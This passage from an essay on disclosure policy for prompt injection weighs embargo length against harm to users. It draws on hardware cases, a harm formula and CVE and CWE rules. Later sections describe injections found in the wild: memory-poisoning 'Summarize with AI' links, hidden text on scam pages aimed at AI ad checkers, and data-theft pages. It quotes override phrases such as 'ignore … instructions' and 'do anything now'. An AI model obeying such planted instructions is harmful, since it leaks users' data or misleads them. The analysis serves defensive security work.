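The judge ruled for the university on 18 July. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* summarises the reasoning. A ban would restrict the researchers' freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and NXP would have had to show convincingly that a pressing social need required it. The judge also found that the university had acted with due care and that any damage would come from NXP's production of a deficient chip, for which NXP was responsible. In a press release quoted in SecureIDNews' *Dutch court denies NXP injunction* (2008), the court added that telling society about serious flaws "allows for mitigating of the risks".

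That last reason applies only if someone outside the vendor can act on the information, as the owners of card systems could. The ruling doesn't establish that Radboud could have published at once, since its researchers had already waited four months and planned to wait nearly three more.

NXP made a serious practical argument that replacing the cards would take some customers months and others years, and that a published method would help criminals in the meantime. GOVCERT.NL, the Dutch government's computer security team, reported in its factsheet *Kwetsbaarheden Mifare Classic chips in toegangspassen* (2011) that the first software for cracking the chips appeared on 23 October, 17 days after the paper. No such tool seems to have been publicly available during the seven months when outsiders knew only that someone had broken the chip, so withholding the details probably kept less skilled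 attackers away.

An injunction against Radboud would not have kept the details secret for years, because it would have stopped only that group. NXP's own account lists three groups with working attacks, including one researcher at University College London, and Plötz posted a thesis with detailed attacks online the same day that Radboud presented its paper.

### What seven months achieved

NXP spent the time developing countermeasures with the companies that install card systems, and offered them its technical notes under non-disclosure agreements. It also introduced a more secure replacement, MIFARE Plus. American Banker's *Oyster System Still Secure, Agency Contends* reports that this chip would not be available in volume until 1 January, after Radboud's publication. Customers could have switched sooner to DESFire, another NXP card, but it cost much more.

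Transport for London, which runs the Oyster card, at first saw no need to replace its cards. ITSO, which oversees smartcards on British public transport, ordered an end to new MIFARE Classic cards after 2009 and the removal of all such cards by the end of 2016. Electronic Payments International says this was a response to Radboud's findings in October. By April 2010, London was moving to more secure cards, according to SecureIDNews (2010). NFC Times reports that more than a million pensioners' passes were due to change first.

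Radboud's 211 days were about a fifteenth of the time between NXP's notice and ITSO's final deadline, and no researcher could reasonably have stayed silent for all of it. Some organisations had switched to an older type of DESFire, which researchers broke in 2011, and GOVCERT.NL warned them that they would eventually have to switch again. Quarkslab (2024) found MIFARE-compatible cards from a Chinese manufacturer in numerous hotels in the United States, Europe and India, and calls the protocol they share with NXP's original "intrinsically broken".

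Workarounds were more useful in the short term. GOVCERT.NL advised organisations to find out whether they used the chip, have guards check the photograph on each card, limit what each card could open and raise an alarm when one card was used in two distant places. Transit companies could look for cloned cards in their transaction records, and Transport for London claimed to have spotted the ones the researchers used. Building managers could do most of this without knowing how CRYPTO1 worked, so the March warning was enough for them to begin.

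### BadUSB: public flaw, private code

Six years later, Nohl studied another flaw in hardware that people already owned. Every USB device contains a controller chip, whose built-in program (its firmware) tells the computer what kind of device it is. Nohl and his colleague Jakob Lell rewrote a thumb drive's firmware so that the drive identified itself as a keyboard and typed commands. The attack works because USB by design lets all kinds of device use the same socket, and many controllers accept new firmware without checking it.

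*USB peripherals can turn against their users*, by Nohl's company SRLabs, lists the difficulties for defenders. Antivirus software can't read the firmware, and an infected drive behaves much as if the user had plugged in a second device. Reinstalling the operating system doesn't help if the thumb drive used to do it is also infected. A 90-day deadline would have had no obvious recipient, because no manufacturer controls USB. Nohl told the BBC that the problem was "structural" and that no single vendor could change the standard, according to an interview quoted in *BadUSB Conference Swag?* (Durusau, 2014).

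Nohl and Lell explained the attack at the Black Hat security conference in August 2014 but did not release their firmware. Nohl considered the flaw unpatchable, according to Engadget's *Security researchers detail 'unpatchable' USB hack* (2014), so he did not think publication would speed up a repair. SRLabs instead published a demonstration for Android phones that people could use to test their defences.

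In late September, Adam Caudill and Brandon Wilson presented the same kind of attack at another conference and put code online. Caudill believed that intelligence agencies probably had the technique already, and that manufacturers would never act while only well-funded attackers could use it. "You have to prove to the world that it's practical," he told Wired, in an interview quoted by Help Net Security's *Researchers release BadUSB attack code*. Caudill (2014), in *On The Ethics of BadUSB*, describes a narrower release than some headlines implied, with two patches for the firmware of one controller made by Phison and a minimal firmware the pair wrote for the same chip.

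Nohl and Lell's secrecy lasted about seven weeks. According to Dark Reading's *When Good USB Devices Go Bad*, they had needed less than two months to reverse-engineer and alter the firmware, and other specialists could do the same once they knew it was possible. Caudill's release could do little to protect drives already sold, because their controllers still accepted new firmware. It may have encouraged manufacturers to protect later models, but that effect is hard to separate from the effect of Nohl and Lell's own announcement.

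The defences discussed that autumn mostly limited what a device could do. *BadUSB* (2014), a guide for company administrators, suggests software that detects typing too fast to be human, and USB hubs that accept only one kind of device in each socket. According to the guide, such a hub gives up the convenience USB was designed for. Vendors of AI agents face much the same trade-off when they consider removing a tool.

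### Spectre and Meltdown: a long embargo among large companies

Modern processors save time by predicting what a program will need next and starting the work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the work leaves traces in its fast memory. Another program can detect those traces by timing how long it takes to fetch data. Meltdown used these traces to let an ordinary program read the operating system's private memory, mostly on Intel processors. Spectre caused a program to leak its own data and affected nearly every modern processor.

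Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the flaws to the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and several academic teams found them independently that year. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, far beyond Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline. They published on 3 January instead, after 216 days, because outsiders had noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system and journalists had begun to work out the reason.

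Companies could not rewire the processors, but they used the embargo to work on other protections. Makers of operating systems moved their private memory out of reach of ordinary programs, which blocked Meltdown. Browser makers made their clocks less precise so that malicious web pages would have more trouble measuring the timing their attacks relied on. The largest cloud companies protected many of their servers before the public knew about the flaws. These changes slowed most programs slightly and some server software considerably. Intel also had to withdraw some of its updates in January 2018 because they made computers restart unexpectedly.

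The secrecy was hard on those outside the group. The developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, heard about the flaws only in late December. The developers of OpenBSD, a related system, and several smaller cloud companies learned of them when the public did, and the cloud companies had to improvise while their larger competitors were already protected. Intel had told some of its big customers but not the US government's cybersecurity team, and members of Congress later asked why.

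Researchers announced further variants in May and August 2018 and have kept finding related flaws since. Intel built protection against Meltdown into later processors. Protection against Spectre still depends on several software defences, because processors get much of their speed from executing instructions speculatively.

### checkm8: no embargo

When an iPhone starts, it first runs a short program stored in read-only memory, which Apple can't change after the chip leaves the factory. On 27 September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX announced on Twitter that this program had an exploitable flaw in phones from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. The researcher published the exploit code, called checkm8, the same day, with no private waiting period beforehand.

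Waiting would have done very little for the owners of those phones. Apple could not change the faulty boot code in them, and it had already stopped using that code in the phones it introduced in 2018. It had also corrected the same mistake in a later part of the startup software, which it can update. The researcher axi0mX found the boot code flaw by studying that correction, and he thought other researchers had probably done the same.

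The limits of the attack also made immediate publication easier to defend. The attacker needed the phone in hand and a cable, restarting the phone removed the effect, and the attack did not by itself reveal the owner's passcode. Hobbyists used it to remove Apple's restrictions from their own phones, and companies that extract evidence for the police used it on other people's phones. Owners who learned of the attack could set a longer passcode, restart the phone after someone else had handled it, or buy a newer one. An embargo would only have delayed those decisions.

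### What the delays could buy

| Case | What nobody could patch | Private notice to full details | What the delay bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIFARE Classic | Encryption in the card's circuits | 211 days, with a public warning after 3 | Time for workarounds and the first plans for replacement |
| BadUSB | Controllers in devices already sold | No embargo on the flaw; about 7 weeks before others released code | A short obstacle for less skilled attackers |
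| Spectre and Meltdown | Processors already sold | 216 days | Software mitigations, mainly for large companies |
| checkm8 | Startup code in read-only memory | None | Nothing |

None of these delays was long enough for anyone to replace the faulty part. The two embargoes were useful because engineers had a specific job to finish, such as separating the operating system's memory or checking transit records for cloned cards. Neither Nohl and Lell nor axi0mX was waiting for anyone to finish such a job.

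Radboud's embargo also did less harm to outsiders than the one on Spectre and Meltdown, though it was almost as long. The owner of an office building in the Netherlands could post a guard at the door from March 2008, but the owner of a small cloud company could do nothing about Spectre in 2017 because nobody had told them about it.

### How far the comparison holds for prompt injection

Spectre is the closest of the four cases to prompt injection, because both flaws come from something the system is supposed to do and researchers keep finding new forms of both. But prompt injection differs from all four in ways that weaken the argument for a long embargo.

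In March 2008, it was news that someone could clone a MIFARE Classic card. Prompt injection has been public since September 2022, so an embargo can conceal only that a particular product is vulnerable to it in a particular way. Radboud's separation of the warning from the attack instructions still makes sense here. In November 2025, Guan or Anthropic could have warned maintainers about the exposed keys without mentioning the pull-request title or the *ps* command.

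An attacker who learns from such a warning that a named tool exposes its keys knows where to look, and writing a deceptive title takes far less skill than breaking CRYPTO1 from only a press statement. The risk is therefore lowest when the warning describes a setting shared by many products, and highest when it names one with an obvious hole.

Prompt injection attacks are also easy to reword. Software for cracking MIFARE cards appeared only after Radboud had published the mathematics, because few people could have worked it out themselves. An attacker, however, can ask a language model for a hundred versions of a malicious email. Keeping the text secret therefore gains little, though keeping the attack's route secret can still help a good deal until the vendor closes it, as with the Teams address in EchoLeak. The history of Spectre suggests that vendors should expect variants and use the embargo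 to develop defences that cover more than the reported example.

NXP's best argument was that its customers needed years. Microsoft and OpenAI can't make that argument about an assistant they host, because a finished change can reach every user within days. The repairs to Copilot and ChatGPT described in the last section took much longer, but the time went into the vendor's own work rather than recalling cards or coordinating hundreds of other companies. An embargo on a hosted product can therefore reasonably end when the vendor has closed the attack route, and the months allowed for Spectre are a poor precedent.

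Coding agents are closer to the older cases because each project's maintainers control the settings, much as each building's owner controlled the doors. Guan also did not send private reports to the smaller makers of such agents, just as the Spectre embargo left out OpenBSD.

Central control also makes Caudill's strategy more likely to work than it was with USB. A company can decide by itself to stop its assistant from loading strangers' images, whereas no company could repair USB alone, however much embarrassment the code caused. Rehberger used this kind of pressure in August 2025. Publication still can't force a vendor to repair the model itself.

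Prompt injection differs from these earlier flaws because users have no safe replacement to wait for. Owners of MIFARE systems could plan a move to DESFire or MIFARE Plus, and iPhone owners could buy a newer phone. NXP could therefore propose delaying disclosure until customers had upgraded. An embargo on prompt injection that lasted until a safe model was on sale would have no foreseeable end.

Interim advice is still useful when there is no replacement. SRLabs gave people a way to test their defences against BadUSB, and a researcher could similarly give an agent's deployers a harmless planted instruction that only tests whether the agent follows it. GOVCERT.NL asked organisations to work out what a cloned card could open and whether their other protections were good enough. Where they were not, it suggested switching off the card reader and having a person control the door. David C gives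 much the same advice about language models.

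## When does delaying publication reduce harm to users?

When a researcher publishes an attack on an AI agent, attackers who didn't know about it can copy it, and users can protect themselves. Delaying publication postpones both. Nobody has measured either effect for prompt injection, but a short formula shows how they trade off and when a fixed-length embargo makes sense.

### A formula for the wait

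Suppose a researcher has written an email that makes an agent leak its user's mail, and the vendor has no patch. Before publication, attackers who found the flaw themselves cause an amount of harm *a* each month. After publication, others copy the attack, and the harm would be *b* a month if users carried on as before. But some users read the warning and disconnect a mailbox or switch off a tool. They avoid a share *m* of the harm, which leaves *b*(1 − *m*). If the researcher publishes at month *T* and adds up the harm over *H* months, the total is

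*aT* + *b*(1 − *m*)(*H* − *T*)

Every extra month of silence adds *a* to the total harm and removes *b*(1 − *m*), so the total is linear in *T*. If *a* is smaller than *b*(1 − *m*), each month of silence reduces harm, and the researcher should never publish. If *a* is larger, the researcher should publish on the first day. A 90-day embargo can be better than both options only if one of these values changes during the embargo.

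The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that attacks cause 2 units of harm a month if the flaw stays secret (*a*) and 6 units a month if it is published and users do nothing to protect themselves (*b*), where one unit is a hundred robbed mailboxes. If warned users can avoid 30% of the harm, publication leaves 4.2 units a month. Over 12 months (*H*), publishing at once results in 50.4 units of harm, compared with 24 for silence. Immediate publication would be better only if warned users could avoid more than two-thirds of the harm.

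Now suppose that at month 2 the vendor ships a protective setting, such as a switch that stops the agent from sending mail to strangers. The setting is off by default, so it helps only users who hear about it, and *m* rises to 0.7 once they do. Publishing at once leads to 26.4 units of harm, with two months at 4.2 and ten at 1.8. Silence still leads to 24, because nobody learns of the setting. Publishing at month 2 gives the lowest total, 22. With these numbers, publishing a month too early adds 2.2 units and a month too late adds only 0.2, so a researcher who isn't sure when the setting will arrive should lean towards waiting for it.

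The embargo helps more if the vendor can stop the attack for everyone at month 2 without users having to do anything, as Microsoft eventually did with EchoLeak. Publishing immediately then causes 8.4 units of harm, while waiting causes 4.

Independent discovery can reverse the first result. If enough attackers find the flaw themselves to raise *a* from 2 to 5, a year of silence causes 60 units of harm, while publishing at once still causes 50.4. The two-month wait is no longer justified even with the protective setting, because users suffer more harm during those months than publication would have caused them.

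| Situation (invented numbers) | Publish at once | Publish at month 2 | Stay silent all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 2, no setting | 50.4 | 46 | 24 |
| *a* = 2, setting at month 2 | 26.4 | 22 | 24 |
| *a* = 5, no setting | 50.4 | 52 | 60 |
| *a* = 5, setting at month 2 | 26.4 | 28 | 60 |

If *a* instead rises gradually, starting at 2 and growing by 0.5 a month, the best time to publish is after about four and a half months, when *a* passes 4.2, even if the vendor has done nothing. A researcher can't observe *a* directly, but a second report of the same flaw or a first real attack would be a good sign that it has risen. CERT/CC similarly shortens an embargo once attackers are using a flaw.

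The length of the period *H* also matters. For an ordinary bug, the period ends when users have installed the patch, but prompt injection has no such end date. If the researcher counts harm over 24 months and the setting arrives at month 2, silence causes 48 units of harm, which is no better than publishing at once, while publishing at month 2 causes 43.6. Over longer periods, silence causes the most harm of the three options.

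Sometimes a warning gives users almost nothing to do. If *m* is zero, publishing at once causes 72 units of harm in the example, three times as much as silence. In August 2026, the security company Adversa AI described an attack on xAI's chatbot Grok that could send a user's name, approximate location and current conversation to an attacker when she asked for a summary of a web page (The Hacker News, 2026). There was no patch, CVE or workaround, though users could stop asking Grok to summarise unfamiliar pages. It is unclear how reliably the attack works, since Adversa reported reproducing it only once.

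### Pressure on the vendor

The example assumes that the protective setting arrives at month 2 whatever the researcher does. The formula's most serious omission is that a vendor may work faster when the public knows about a flaw or will learn about it on a fixed date.

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, model how the threat of publication affects when a vendor releases a patch. In their model, a public body such as CERT/CC decides how long to protect the vendor from publication, and the vendor then decides when to release its patch. The vendor typically releases it later than is best for society, so the public body does best to shorten the protected period so that the patch comes sooner. Arora and colleagues also found that a longer period doesn't always produce a better patch.

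In an extension of their model that is especially relevant to prompt injection, some users can protect themselves with workarounds. Publication then does less damage, so the public body can threaten it sooner and has more influence over the vendor. However, workarounds can sometimes raise total harm, because users who can't apply them may suffer from the earlier publication. An office worker whose employer controls her agent's settings could easily be one of those users.

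With the invented numbers, a vendor that would take two months in private must release the setting within about five days of publication for publishing at once to work as well as waiting. If the vendor would take six months in private, two weeks is fast enough. Immediate publication therefore makes most sense when a vendor is slow in private but could act quickly if it wanted to. The image leaks in Amp and Jules, which Rehberger published in August 2025, are probably flaws where this matters, since Amp's repair suggests that the work was not very hard.

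Arora and colleagues assume that the vendor can produce a patch. When no patch for prompt injection exists, publicity can only push the vendor to release partial measures sooner, such as a protective setting or blocking external images. If the vendor has no useful change left to make, the case for publication depends on what users and deployers can do with the warning.

The formula also assumes that users and attackers learn of the attack on the same day. Radboud's researchers avoided this in 2008 by announcing that the MIFARE Classic was insecure months before they explained how to break it. If a warning on day one protected users as well as full publication would and didn't help attackers, the total in the example would fall to 8.8 units, compared with 22 for publishing everything at month 2. The warning would probably prompt some attackers to look for the flaw, but it would still be the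 better choice until *a* passed 5. A vague warning may protect fewer users than a detailed one, because people are less likely to give up a useful tool over a danger that nobody has shown them.

A fuller calculation would also include the hours of work that users lose by taking precautions. If every user disconnected their mailbox, *m* would be close to 1 and the calculated harm would be close to zero, but nobody would have a working email agent. The lost hours matter more when the attack is unlikely.

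### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

Researchers have estimated something close to *a* for ordinary software by studying how often two people independently find the same flaw. If this is rare, an embargo does users little harm. Two 2017 studies produced quite different estimates.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by Ablon and Bogart for the RAND Corporation, examined about 200 zero-days, which are flaws that somebody has found and kept from the vendor. CyberScoop reports that outsiders had discovered 0.87% of a given stock of these flaws after 90 days, about 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years, and that a zero-day lasted 6.9 years on average before it became public and received a patch.

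In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) looked for flaws that two different parties had reported to the vendor. They collected more than 2,600 vulnerabilities from the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. Overall, 12.7% had more than one finder, and the share ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report.

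RAND estimates that about one flaw in 115 would be known to an outsider by the end of a 90-day embargo. Herr and colleagues put the figure at about one in eight, though over no fixed period. The difference is probably due largely to what each team could observe. RAND's researchers, Ablon and Bogart, could hardly count a rival who found the same flaw and also kept quiet. BASIC, a London think tank, considers RAND's annual estimate of 5.7% too low, partly because it leaves out other parties working on the same software. Herr and colleagues counted people who wanted to report what they found, often in popular products that many others were examining at the same time.

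The label "duplicate" can also be unreliable. A July 2017 version of their paper relied on labels in Chrome's bug database, but many of the supposed duplicates came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting the same thing twice. They removed these by hand, and the rates for Chrome and Firefox fell slightly. Duplicates would be even harder to count for prompt injection because some triagers use the word loosely.

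The high share of repeat discoveries in the first month weakens the case for embargoes, since the vendor is then still working on the problem. The share may be high partly because vendors fix bugs quickly, and a fixed bug can't be found again. But discoveries do cluster. Herr and colleagues cite Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL that went unnoticed for three years before two separate teams found it within a few days of each other. An embargo that is safe at first can therefore stop protecting users within a week.

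In *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, presented at a security conference, Ablon, Herr and colleagues explained that a low rate of rediscovery doesn't settle what to do with a flaw. The rate may be low because flaws are hard to find, in which case keeping one secret is fairly safe. Or there may be so many flaws that two people rarely find the same one. In that case, telling the vendor about one protects users only modestly, because attackers have plenty of others.

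Prompt injection seems closer to the second situation if one counts exact wordings than if one counts routes for getting data out. Two attackers will almost never write the same malicious email, so the rediscovery rate for an exact text is close to zero, but a different email can work just as well. The value of *a* therefore depends on how many attackers have any text that gets the same data out. A count of this kind might be much higher than either 2017 estimate, since data can leave a product in only a limited number of ways. Varonis, for example, found CoSnitch partly by questioning Copilot itself.

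*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a related conclusion from a game between vendors, users and a hacker. Disclosure, which in this game means releasing a software update, can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for unknown flaws with little effort. If searching takes a lot of effort, the update mainly shows the hacker where to look. No update fully fixes prompt injection, but the same consideration applies to publishing a researcher's article, because an embargo conceals less when the attack is easy to find independently.

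### Sharing injections like malware

Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, wants to abandon embargoes for most prompt injections. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025), he argues that researchers should treat an injection as they treat malware. Malware is an inherent risk of any computer that can run whatever its owner installs, and nobody claims to have fixed it. When researchers find a new malicious program, they share a fingerprint of the file as soon as possible so that everyone's security software can recognise it, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft or Apple and waiting for a fix.

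Bargury writes that blocking one prompt does little when no patch exists, because another that works will often appear the same day. He adds that if the vendor calls the flaw fixed, customers relax when they shouldn't. In his view, making an agent more capable also makes it more useful to an attacker who takes control of it, and each vendor has chosen a trade-off between power and safety for its customers. A working injection shows customers what that choice means, so keeping it private, he argues, takes away their chance to make an informed decision and spares the vendor public criticism.

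He would reserve private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture. Vendors sometimes take risks without realising it, and a report can then lead to a real fix. The Teams address that carried data past Microsoft's restrictions in EchoLeak would be an obvious example.

At least one large vendor, Google, accepts the premise. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google still asks researchers to report attacks privately, so it evidently doesn't think Bargury's conclusion follows. Willison asks whether anyone will care without a headline-grabbing attack that causes real economic harm, a worry that supports Bargury's wish for public demonstrations.

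Defenders can share information about malware more safely than information about prompt injections. A file's fingerprint, or hash, is a short string computed from its contents. It lets defenders recognise the file but doesn't let anyone run it, so sharing it helps defenders without helping attackers. An injection has no useful equivalent, because the hash of a malicious email would match only that exact text, and an attacker can change one word. Defenders need the text itself to train a filter or test an agent, and anyone who has the text can use it in an attack.

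Publishing the text of a prompt injection puts a working copy of it on the web, where AI agents may read it. The security company Palo Alto Networks opens its article about injections with a notice asking AI agents not to follow the commands quoted in the article.

Researchers also usually find malware because somebody is already using it, and the criminals who wrote it learn nothing from the shared fingerprint. A researcher who invents a new injection may be the only person who knows about it, in which case publishing it creates new attackers. In the formula, *a* is already close to *b* for malware in circulation, so an embargo would prevent little harm. Bargury's proposal is therefore convincing for injections that researchers find in real emails or web pages, but less so for ones they invent.

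It can also be hard to separate the prompt from the architecture. Aim Labs needed a working email to prove that the route through Teams leaked data. Under Bargury's rule, in January 2025 it could have published the wording that got past Microsoft's classifier and kept the route to itself until May. Attackers would still have needed a way to get the data out, but they could have used the wording immediately to plant false information in Copilot's answers. But every other vendor could have trained its filter on the wording. Whether publishing it early is worthwhile depends on how quickly attackers copy a new trick.

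### A technique worth withholding

Delaying publication is most justified for a new technique that works on many products and that an unskilled person can copy. A skilled researcher might need months to find such a technique. Once it was published, anyone could paste it into an email, and the users of dozens of products would have no advisory with instructions on what to change.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *a* is 0.5 because hardly anyone has found the technique, *b* is 20 because so many people could copy it, and *m* is 0.1. Over a year, immediate publication leads to 216 units of harm, while silence leads to 6. Immediate publication would be better only if independent discovery raised *a* above 18, so even a good deal of it wouldn't change the answer.

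OpenAI's "fake reasoning" attacks come fairly close to a case where delaying publication helps even without a patch. They became much less effective once the company trained a model against them, so if an outsider had found the technique first, a private report could have given OpenAI time to do that training. The attacks were direct injections, so they would have endangered someone else's mailbox only if they also worked from inside an email.

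A technique that works on every developer's models is hard to keep secret, because the researcher would have to tell all of those developers. Telling only the largest companies would leave out the smaller ones, as the Spectre embargo did. Developers of open models can train a better version, but they can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

The argument also depends on *b* being large, meaning that attackers copy what researchers publish. By 2026, several companies had searched for prompt injections in actual use.

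### Who is using injections, and where did they get them?

Microsoft found the clearest case of copying, though not from security research. Over 60 days, its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that contained both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stored this, it could favour the company in later conversations about topics such as health or investments.

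Every company in the sample was a real business, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free marketing tools, including a code package called CiteMET and a website that generates the links. The tools' makers advertised them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time.

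Varonis used the same prefilled link feature in its attacks on Copilot. Marketers apparently discovered it without help from security researchers, which suggests that an embargo on the basic idea would have achieved little. The case also shows how fast an injection can spread once somebody turns it into a tool, since companies needed only to install a plugin. Researchers therefore have reason to be more careful about releasing finished attack software than about explaining how an attack works.

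Microsoft handled its own findings much as Bargury recommends. It published examples of the prompts and ready-made searches for finding links in an organisation's email that lead to AI assistants and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". The companies using these prompts already knew them, so publication mainly helped the people receiving them.

In March 2026, Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, documented more hostile uses on web pages designed to make AI systems delete data, reveal sensitive information or make unauthorised payments. The most elaborate was a scam page selling "military glasses" at a false discount, with 24 attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it. The text of these attempts was too small to see, the same colour as the background or assembled by a script after the page loaded. Unit 42 had no confirmed case of such an attack working against an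 ad checker in use.

Attackers certainly copied some of the wording on the pages Unit 42 observed. They told the AI that it was in "god mode" or "developer mode", or asked it to "do anything now". Hobbyists had shared these phrases as jailbreaks for years, and no researcher's embargo would have covered them. Unit 42 also lists more advanced methods, but part of that list comes from other researchers' demonstrations, so the list isn't proof that criminals had adopted those methods.

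Google addressed the question of copying most directly. In April 2026 it reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages a month. Google searched for familiar phrases such as "ignore … instructions", had Gemini judge the purpose of each match, and then had people check the results. Most matches in early trials were harmless articles about prompt injection. The real injections included jokes, attempts to promote a business, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away, one of which sent them to a page of endless text.

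Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and these were crude. It did not see significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. A few pages contained instructions for the reader's AI to delete every file on the machine, but Google thought these were unlikely to work. But the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, it would roughly triple in a year, although Google gives no count to show how large the problem was at the start.

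Other companies have since reported attacks with a clearer criminal purpose. Forcepoint found ten injections on live web pages, aimed at committing fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Zscaler described two campaigns, covered in the magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One imitated software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other posed as a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers raised their pages' search rankings so that agents would be more likely to read them, and hid the instructions from human visitors.

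None of these reports shows attackers using a researcher's published injection. This is some evidence against the large *b* in the case for secrecy, but Google's search could easily have missed such copying. It covered web pages but not private email or most social media. It also started from well-known phrases, which a copy of the EchoLeak email probably would not have matched, since that email never mentioned an AI.

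Embargoes may also partly explain the lack of copying. Microsoft had stopped EchoLeak before Aim Labs published it, so a criminal who copied the email would have gained nothing. Researchers have released few working attacks on popular assistants before a fix, so there is little evidence of what happens when they do. The unfixed agents in Rehberger's August 2025 series would make a better test, but Google's search doesn't separate them from the rest.

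Taken at face value, the evidence suggests that both *a* and *b* were low in early 2026, at least on the open web. If harm before publication is low, users suffer little harm during a short wait for a vendor to close a specific route. That doesn't justify a long silence when the vendor has nothing left to do. If few attackers copy published research, *b* is only slightly larger than *a*, and even a modest response from users makes publication the better choice. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 2.5, publication is better as long as warned users avoid more than a fifth of the harm.

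Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, partly because attackers now use agents of their own. That would raise both *a* and *b*, so embargoes could become either more or less useful. The expected increase also makes it more important to spot injections early in real attacks, because by then the attackers already have the injection and further secrecy mostly keeps it from their targets.

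## How do users learn of an open weakness, and what can they do about it?

Publishing an attack helps users only if the warning reaches someone who can act on it. For an ordinary bug, scanning software compares the CVE record with what a company has installed and alerts an administrator, who installs the fixed version, so other employees don't have to read anything. With prompt injection, the vendor may never issue an advisory, and even if it does, there may be no fixed version to install.

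### When does a prompt injection get a CVE number?

Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, organisations that assign CVE numbers should do so whether or not a fix is available. They must not decide solely on the type of technology, so a vendor can't refuse a number just because its product uses AI or runs in the cloud. They should also assign a number to a vulnerability and publish it if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the vendor has to act or assess the risk. This last condition fits many prompt injections, because much of the office worker's exposure depends on settings that her employer controls.

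Other rules make a number less likely. Bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection method should not normally count as a vulnerability, so the EchoLeak email that slipped past Microsoft's classifier would probably not qualify by itself, though the route through Teams probably would. The rules make an exception for fundamentally ineffective methods, and a researcher could argue that the exception covers a filter that recognises only one wording.

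Default settings can also count as a vulnerability, such as when an assistant is set by default to read emails from strangers and send mail without asking. The organisation that assigns CVE numbers should treat such settings as a vulnerability if they allow direct exploitation or lead to surprising or poorly documented behaviour. It may decline if the defaults are "consistently well-documented and widely-known". A vendor can therefore strengthen its case against a CVE number by adding a paragraph to its documentation after a report, although one new paragraph does little to make the risk widely known.

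Another rule covers products that are vulnerable because of how some other product works. If developers can use the other product securely, each application that uses it insecurely gets its own number. If no secure way exists, all the applications share one. For prompt injection, a number for each vulnerable application seems the better reading, because developers can limit what a hijacked model is able to do and the rules favour separate numbers in doubtful cases. A single number for everything built on a language model would also be useless to an administrator. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, support this reading. They describe a draft guide on numbering AI flaws, including prompt injection, and record the view that most problems arise in applications rather than in models.

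The vendor usually has the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is public and the vendor declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if it is, have someone else assign the number. If the flaw is secret and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to use a dispute procedure.

The August 2026 edition added a rule that a vendor loses its right to go first unless it offers a way to request a number without terms that would prevent anyone from publishing the record. A researcher could use this rule if the vendor's only reporting channel is a bounty programme with a confidentiality clause.

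Services that run only on the vendor's servers can get CVE numbers too. If a record lists only such services, it must have the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". A record may identify the affected product by dates or version numbers, and dates suit an assistant whose users never see a version number. Such a record often appears after the repair, as EchoLeak's did, but an administrator can still use the dates to decide which months of logs to search.

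### A category with an uncertain border

A CWE number identifies a type of weakness rather than a single flaw, so that people can find all the flaws of that type. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the CWE list, added *CWE-1427*, the category for prompt injection, in November 2024. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that stops the model from telling the data apart from the developer's instructions.

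It is unclear how far this covers indirect prompt injection, the main danger to the office worker. MITRE notes that a different category, which it doesn't name, might be needed if the real problem is that the developer built a prompt from untrustworthy third-party sources, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection".

MITRE is also rather optimistic about remedies. It rates cleaning user-controlled input as highly effective, which can be true when the input has a fixed format. In its first example, an application asks for two CWE numbers and explains the difference between them. The developer can reject any input that doesn't look like a CWE number, but an email has no fixed format to check. In another example, a chatbot holds a secret token, and the developer adds an instruction to refuse any request for it. MITRE considers the risk "significantly mitigated" by this, although an attacker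 can reword the request as often as they like. MITRE also suggests keeping secrets out of the prompt altogether, which is much better advice.

Few vulnerability records use the category for prompt injection. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 29 such records in mid-November 2026. By comparison, Rehberger published 27 posts about hijacked AI products in August 2025 alone.

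### Why version numbers suit a permanent weakness badly

One record on CIRCL's page concerns DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source AI tool. It lists 53 affected versions one by one, from 2.0 to 2.52.0, and advises users to upgrade to 2.53.0. When an upgrade removes the flaw, this is all a scanner needs. Even then, the list may be incomplete, because it omits version 1.17.8, the subject of the researcher's original submission. Someone still using that version could wrongly conclude that they were safe.

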